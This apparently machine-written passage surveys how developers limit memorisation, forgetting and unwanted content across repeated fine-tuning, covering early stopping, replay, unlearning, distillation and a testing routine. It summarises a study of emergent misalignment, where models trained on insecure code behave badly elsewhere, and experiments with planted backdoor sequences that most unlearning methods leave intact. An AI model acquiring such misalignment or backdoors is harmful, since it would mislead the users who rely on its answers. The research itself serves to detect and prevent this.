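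Neither measure is designed to detect memorisation, which often begins before either reaches its best value. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore tried a third rule, based on partial copying. They gave the model the opening of each training example and measured what share of the four-, five- and six-token sequences in the example's next 20 tokens appeared anywhere in the model's output. Twenty tokens contain 48 such sequences, so a model that reproduces 12 of them scores 25%. Examples that the model later copied word for word usually had high scores beforehand. The researchers stopped training when the average score passed 20%.

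They also tested a penalty that discourages the model from becoming much more confident about such sequences than it was before fine-tuning. The table gives the share of training examples that the model could continue exactly for 20 tokens.

| Model | Usual stopping rules | Stop at 20% partial copying | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
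| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

Early stopping left task scores on average 7% to 9% below the models' best, a loss Slack and Al Moubayed describe as minimal. The penalty lowered scores by about 5%, and it requires running the original model alongside the one in training. Neither method prevents memorisation. At a rate of 5.5%, a model trained on 5,000 examples can still copy about 275 of them, and these carry over into the next round if the developer continues training.

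Early stopping can also prevent some unwanted behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, in two runs each, then asked them to complete sentences unrelated to code. They counted a model as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. Two models were misaligned in both runs and three others in one run, making seven cases.

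In five of the seven cases, the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%, and the average for all seven was 93%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was safe for only the first 8 of 40 steps, but by then it had learned nearly the whole task.

This gap depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No checkpoint had learned 90% of the task and was still aligned. The advice was probably too similar to the misbehaviour the test measured.

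A stopping rule also detects only the problems it measures. Of the insecure-code runs, 15 showed either misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, but only five showed both.

An early checkpoint may already contain a weaker form of the behaviour. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3 235B behaved much like the fully trained one. If a developer continues training from such a checkpoint on the same data, the next round may bring the behaviour to full strength. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for only one round, so their results don't show how many short rounds a model can safely go through.

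Some commercial services don't let developers choose a checkpoint but do let them lower the learning rate. Fine-tuning GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Replay protects good and bad content alike

Ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that protects what the model learned earlier. Replay adds one by mixing earlier training data, or text like it, into the new round. If an update makes the model worse at predicting the replayed text, the loss rises, and later updates correct the damage.

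Marek and colleagues got the best results by penalising changes in the model's predictions:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measure the change against a frozen copy of the model from before the round, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token this is

Σ p(old) × log(p(old) / p(new))

where the sum runs over every possible next token.

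Suppose the frozen copy assigns a probability of 0.9 to Pellam Shipping as Tomas Reuter's employer and 0.1 to Orsett Bank, and new training would reverse these probabilities. If the replayed text includes a question about Reuter's employer, the reversal adds 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or 1.76, to the divergence. The penalty is the same whether the Pellam answer is correct, outdated or private.

Developers often can't replay the original data because they never had it. Marek and colleagues showed that the frozen copy can write a substitute. They fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on maths and found that its own samples were about as effective as real pretraining text at preventing forgetting. They also taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data when given only the marker that opens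 a text. Penalising changes to its predictions on these passages almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge.

Replaying text from another model's pretraining set was riskier. Training Llama to predict this text without the KL penalty caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as the new task. Replay also couldn't prevent forgetting in models already near capacity. Most of their experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they provide little evidence about many rounds in a row.

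Replay can also improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of a target subject, with or without more web text mixed in. Without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to match the replay model on instruction following, 1.49 times on maths, and 1.09 times on code. In 8-billion-parameter models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by up to 2%.

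Replay helped less when the model had already seen much of the target data in pretraining. It may help by reducing overfitting to a small dataset, but Kotha and Liang didn't measure whether it also reduced memorisation. If replay makes up a share ρ of the steps, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, so a replay share of one quarter means a third more steps.

Neither study tested what replay does to unwanted content, but the mechanism suggests that the source of the text matters:

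- **Reusing old examples** renews the model's memory of each one, including any mistakes or private details.
- **Fresh text of the same kind,** which Kotha and Liang used, supports the general skill without repeating a particular record.
- **Self-generated text** mostly contains what the model writes often. It may include many copies of a common licence notice but is unlikely to include one customer's address.

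Self-generated replay can also put a deleted mistake back into the data, as the practice answers did in the kettle example. It is safer to generate the replay data with the base model, or with the last checkpoint known to be free of the mistake. But a penalty that keeps the new model's predictions close to the base model's can also undo useful changes from earlier rounds.

### Removing content after a round

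If unwanted content is already in the weights, the developer can fine-tune on clean data or use machine unlearning, which is designed to remove the effect of chosen training examples. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods on small models. Three acted during training, three were forms of fine-tuning and eleven were forms of unlearning.

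The training data included two kinds of planted sequence. "Noise" sequences were ordinary text with some tokens altered at random, and "backdoor" sequences contained a trigger followed by one token repeated to the end. The table shows selected results for noise sequences in a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia.

| Method | Noise sequences reproduced | Perplexity on other text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
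| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
| Fine-tune on corrected versions | 0% | 74.8 | 5 seconds |
| Fine-tune on all the unaffected data | 0% | 51.7 | 61 minutes |
| Remove selected weights (BalancedSubnet) | 0% | 57.2 | 93 seconds |

Fine-tuning on the corrected sequences was fast but made the model worse at other text. Using the rest of the data instead avoided this problem but took about 770 times as long. This fits the earlier finding that memorised text fades when a model trains for long enough on data that doesn't include it. For a large language model, the rest of the data would be most of the pretraining corpus.

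Sakarvadia and colleagues' BalancedSubnet method looks for weights that are needed to reproduce the memorised sequences but not for other text, then sets them to zero. It was the only unlearning method that removed the backdoors from this model, but it also raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The other ten methods left at least 93% of the backdoor sequences in place, though most removed nearly all the planted noise. A developer who tests a method on only one kind of planted text could therefore badly misjudge it.

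After about four minutes of BalancedSubnet, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce 7% of a set of known memorised sequences, down from 89%, and its perplexity had risen from 19.5 to 22.7. The tests prompted the model with the sequences' original openings. Sakarvadia and colleagues didn't report whether the sequences returned after further training, so even a score of 0% wouldn't mean that the method had erased them.

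Another approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, applied it to passwords, keys and other secrets memorised by models that write code. Their version targets the secret and tries to preserve the code around it. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it reduced memorisation of the targeted samples by 94% and kept 99% of the model's performance. It took 47 seconds per sample, or about 13 hours for 1,000.

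Chu and colleagues decide when a model has forgotten a sample by comparing the sample's score with the average for code the model never saw. Qwen2.5-Coder correctly predicted 41% of tokens in unseen code, so they treat a score below that as safe. The comparison is useful, but ordinary code is much easier to predict than a random key. A model that correctly predicted 40% of a random key would pass this test while still leaking much of the key. Comparing secrets with unseen secrets of the same format is a better test.

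### Unlearned content can return in the next round

If a developer makes a model unlearn something after one round of fine-tuning, the next round may bring it back, even if the new data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated which new data causes this. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B Chat trained on questions about 200 invented authors, and used three methods to make it unlearn ten of those authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the ten authors' full names.

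The first dataset contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors. Training on the second dataset consistently restored more of the missing names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on it restored names that the first dataset did not restore at all. The form of the question mattered more than its subject, even though only the first dataset's examples could contain the ten authors' names.

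This fits the account of stored facts in which questions with similar wording share internal features. Unlearning may suppress answers to one form of question as a group, and training on that form could then make the whole group available again. Huang and colleagues, whose formulas describe rebound in alignment training, propose a related mechanism in which unlearning can lower the total probability of replies that contain a fact without changing their relative probabilities. New data that resembles those replies can then raise the total again. Their account covers facts learned in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining.

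If a company uses the same question format in every round, the next ordinary batch of data may restore deleted answers. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the unwanted questions in varied forms before unlearning them. This also made unlearning faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities.

Newer unlearning methods make deleted content harder to relearn, but not as hard as it is for a model that never saw the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned versions of Llama 2 again on the deleted content. Models from three common methods recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not as much as retraining on clean data did.

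Repeating unlearning after every round causes further problems. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), one unlearning request can make the model partly forget the content of later, similar requests. Unlearning that content again changes the weights more than necessary, and the damage to general performance builds up. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* that repeated interventions can also reduce the capacity left for useful knowledge, while other pathways in the model restore the old content.

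The order of earlier rounds matters too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that unlearning methods using only gradients from the unwanted data can produce different results depending on the order of the model's training stages. If these methods ignore that order, they can't always match retraining without the data. So developers shouldn't assume that unlearning settings that worked after round two will work after round five.

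### Training a fresh model on the cleaned model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can remove content that unlearning only hides, provided that the student's starting weights don't already contain it.

The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, including on Korean text. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student copied from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it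 about as slowly as the English-only teacher.

The bilingual student only had to suppress its Korean to match the teacher, so the knowledge stayed in its weights. Once the outputs matched, the loss was close to zero and there was almost no gradient to remove it. The randomly initialised student started with no Korean, and the teacher's outputs gave it little opportunity to learn any.

A developer usually won't have a perfectly clean teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Fresh students again relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the teachers did. Results were worse when unlearning had left more of the skill visible in the teacher's outputs.

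Training from random weights is expensive. As a compromise, the researchers damaged the cleaned model's weights and then repaired them by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × cleaned weights + α × β × random weights

This method closely resembles "shrink and perturb", a technique from image classifiers, with 1 − α in place of λ and β setting the size of the noise. A larger α makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn but requires more repair. At its strongest, the method made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires the developer to check all of it.

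The results were weaker in a larger model. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, the knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.9%. They blame this partly on the small amount of repair data, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. Their retraining tests also supplied the missing content, so they are weaker evidence than tests that withhold it, though the comparison with a model that never had the skill partly makes up for this.

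Lee and colleagues studied broad skills, but distillation also seems to filter out individual passages. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter student. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them.

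This student, which started from a pretrained model and trained on the same million passages as the teacher, still memorised 0.07% of them, compared with 0.17% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training a student on text written by the teacher, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages the teacher had memorised.

For a single round of fine-tuning, a developer can distil the latest model into the base model. This is a form of restarting that takes much less compute than training from random weights. The developer should leave the unwanted records out of the distillation text and check the latest model for unwanted traits, because its outputs can pass them to the base model. Anything the base model already contained will remain.

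### A routine for checking each round

Unwanted content can remain in a model without appearing in its ordinary answers, so developers should run the same tests after every round. Four tests, used together, can detect most of the problems described so far.

1. **Canaries.** Before the first round, plant about 100 artificial records that end in random codes, and measure their exposure after each round. Include some with a repeated pattern as well, since Sakarvadia and colleagues found that methods which remove random sequences may leave patterned ones.
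2. **Loss on old data.** Track deleted examples separately from old examples that the model should still handle well. Rising loss is good news for the first group and a sign of forgetting in the second.
3. **Reworded questions.** Ask about deleted or corrected facts in several forms, including reversed questions, and sample more than one answer to each.
4. **A brief retraining test.** Fine-tune a copy of the model on half of the deleted answers, then ask about the other half. Keep the question format the same, because that is what restored most answers in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. Discard the copy afterwards.

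Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can peak partway through retraining and then decline, so they measure it at every step and report the highest value. But the highest of many measurements partly reflects luck, so the developer needs to run the same test on a control model that never saw the deleted data. If the control gives as many of the deleted answers as the tested model, the tested model's answers came from guessing or from the retraining itself. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things.

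Suppose a shop trains a model on 200 wrong guarantee periods and 100 canaries with four-digit codes in round one. It deletes all of them before round two, adds the correct periods and continues through round three. The control starts from the base model and trains on the same data without the wrong periods or the canaries. These invented results show what the shop might find:

| Test | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control |
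|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical canary exposure | 9.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss per token on wrong answers | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Wrong answer, original question | 97% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong answer, reworded questions | 90% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong answer after brief retraining | – | 61% | 44% | 12% |

The reworded questions show that some of the wrong answers still compete with the correct ones after round three. The retraining test brings back 44%, compared with 12% in the control, so many of the others are hidden. If the shop asked only the original questions, it would conclude that the wrong answers had gone, because the model gives them no more often than the control does.

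The canary results support this. An exposure of 2.8 puts a typical code around 1,440th out of 10,000. If the model had never seen the 100 codes, half of them would almost never rank that high. The loss on the wrong answers has also stayed below the control's and barely changed between rounds two and three, so another round or two of similar training is unlikely to remove what remains.

If the wrong answers were embarrassing but harmless, the shop might add more varied corrections and carry on. If they contained customers' private details, it should go back to a checkpoint from before round one and retrain without those details. If every row had matched the control, the shop could say only that these tests had found nothing.

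The control needs more compute than the other tests because it takes an extra training run on all the data the developer has kept. The developer can run the other tests after every round and train a control only when those tests give a worrying result, or before relying on an important deletion.
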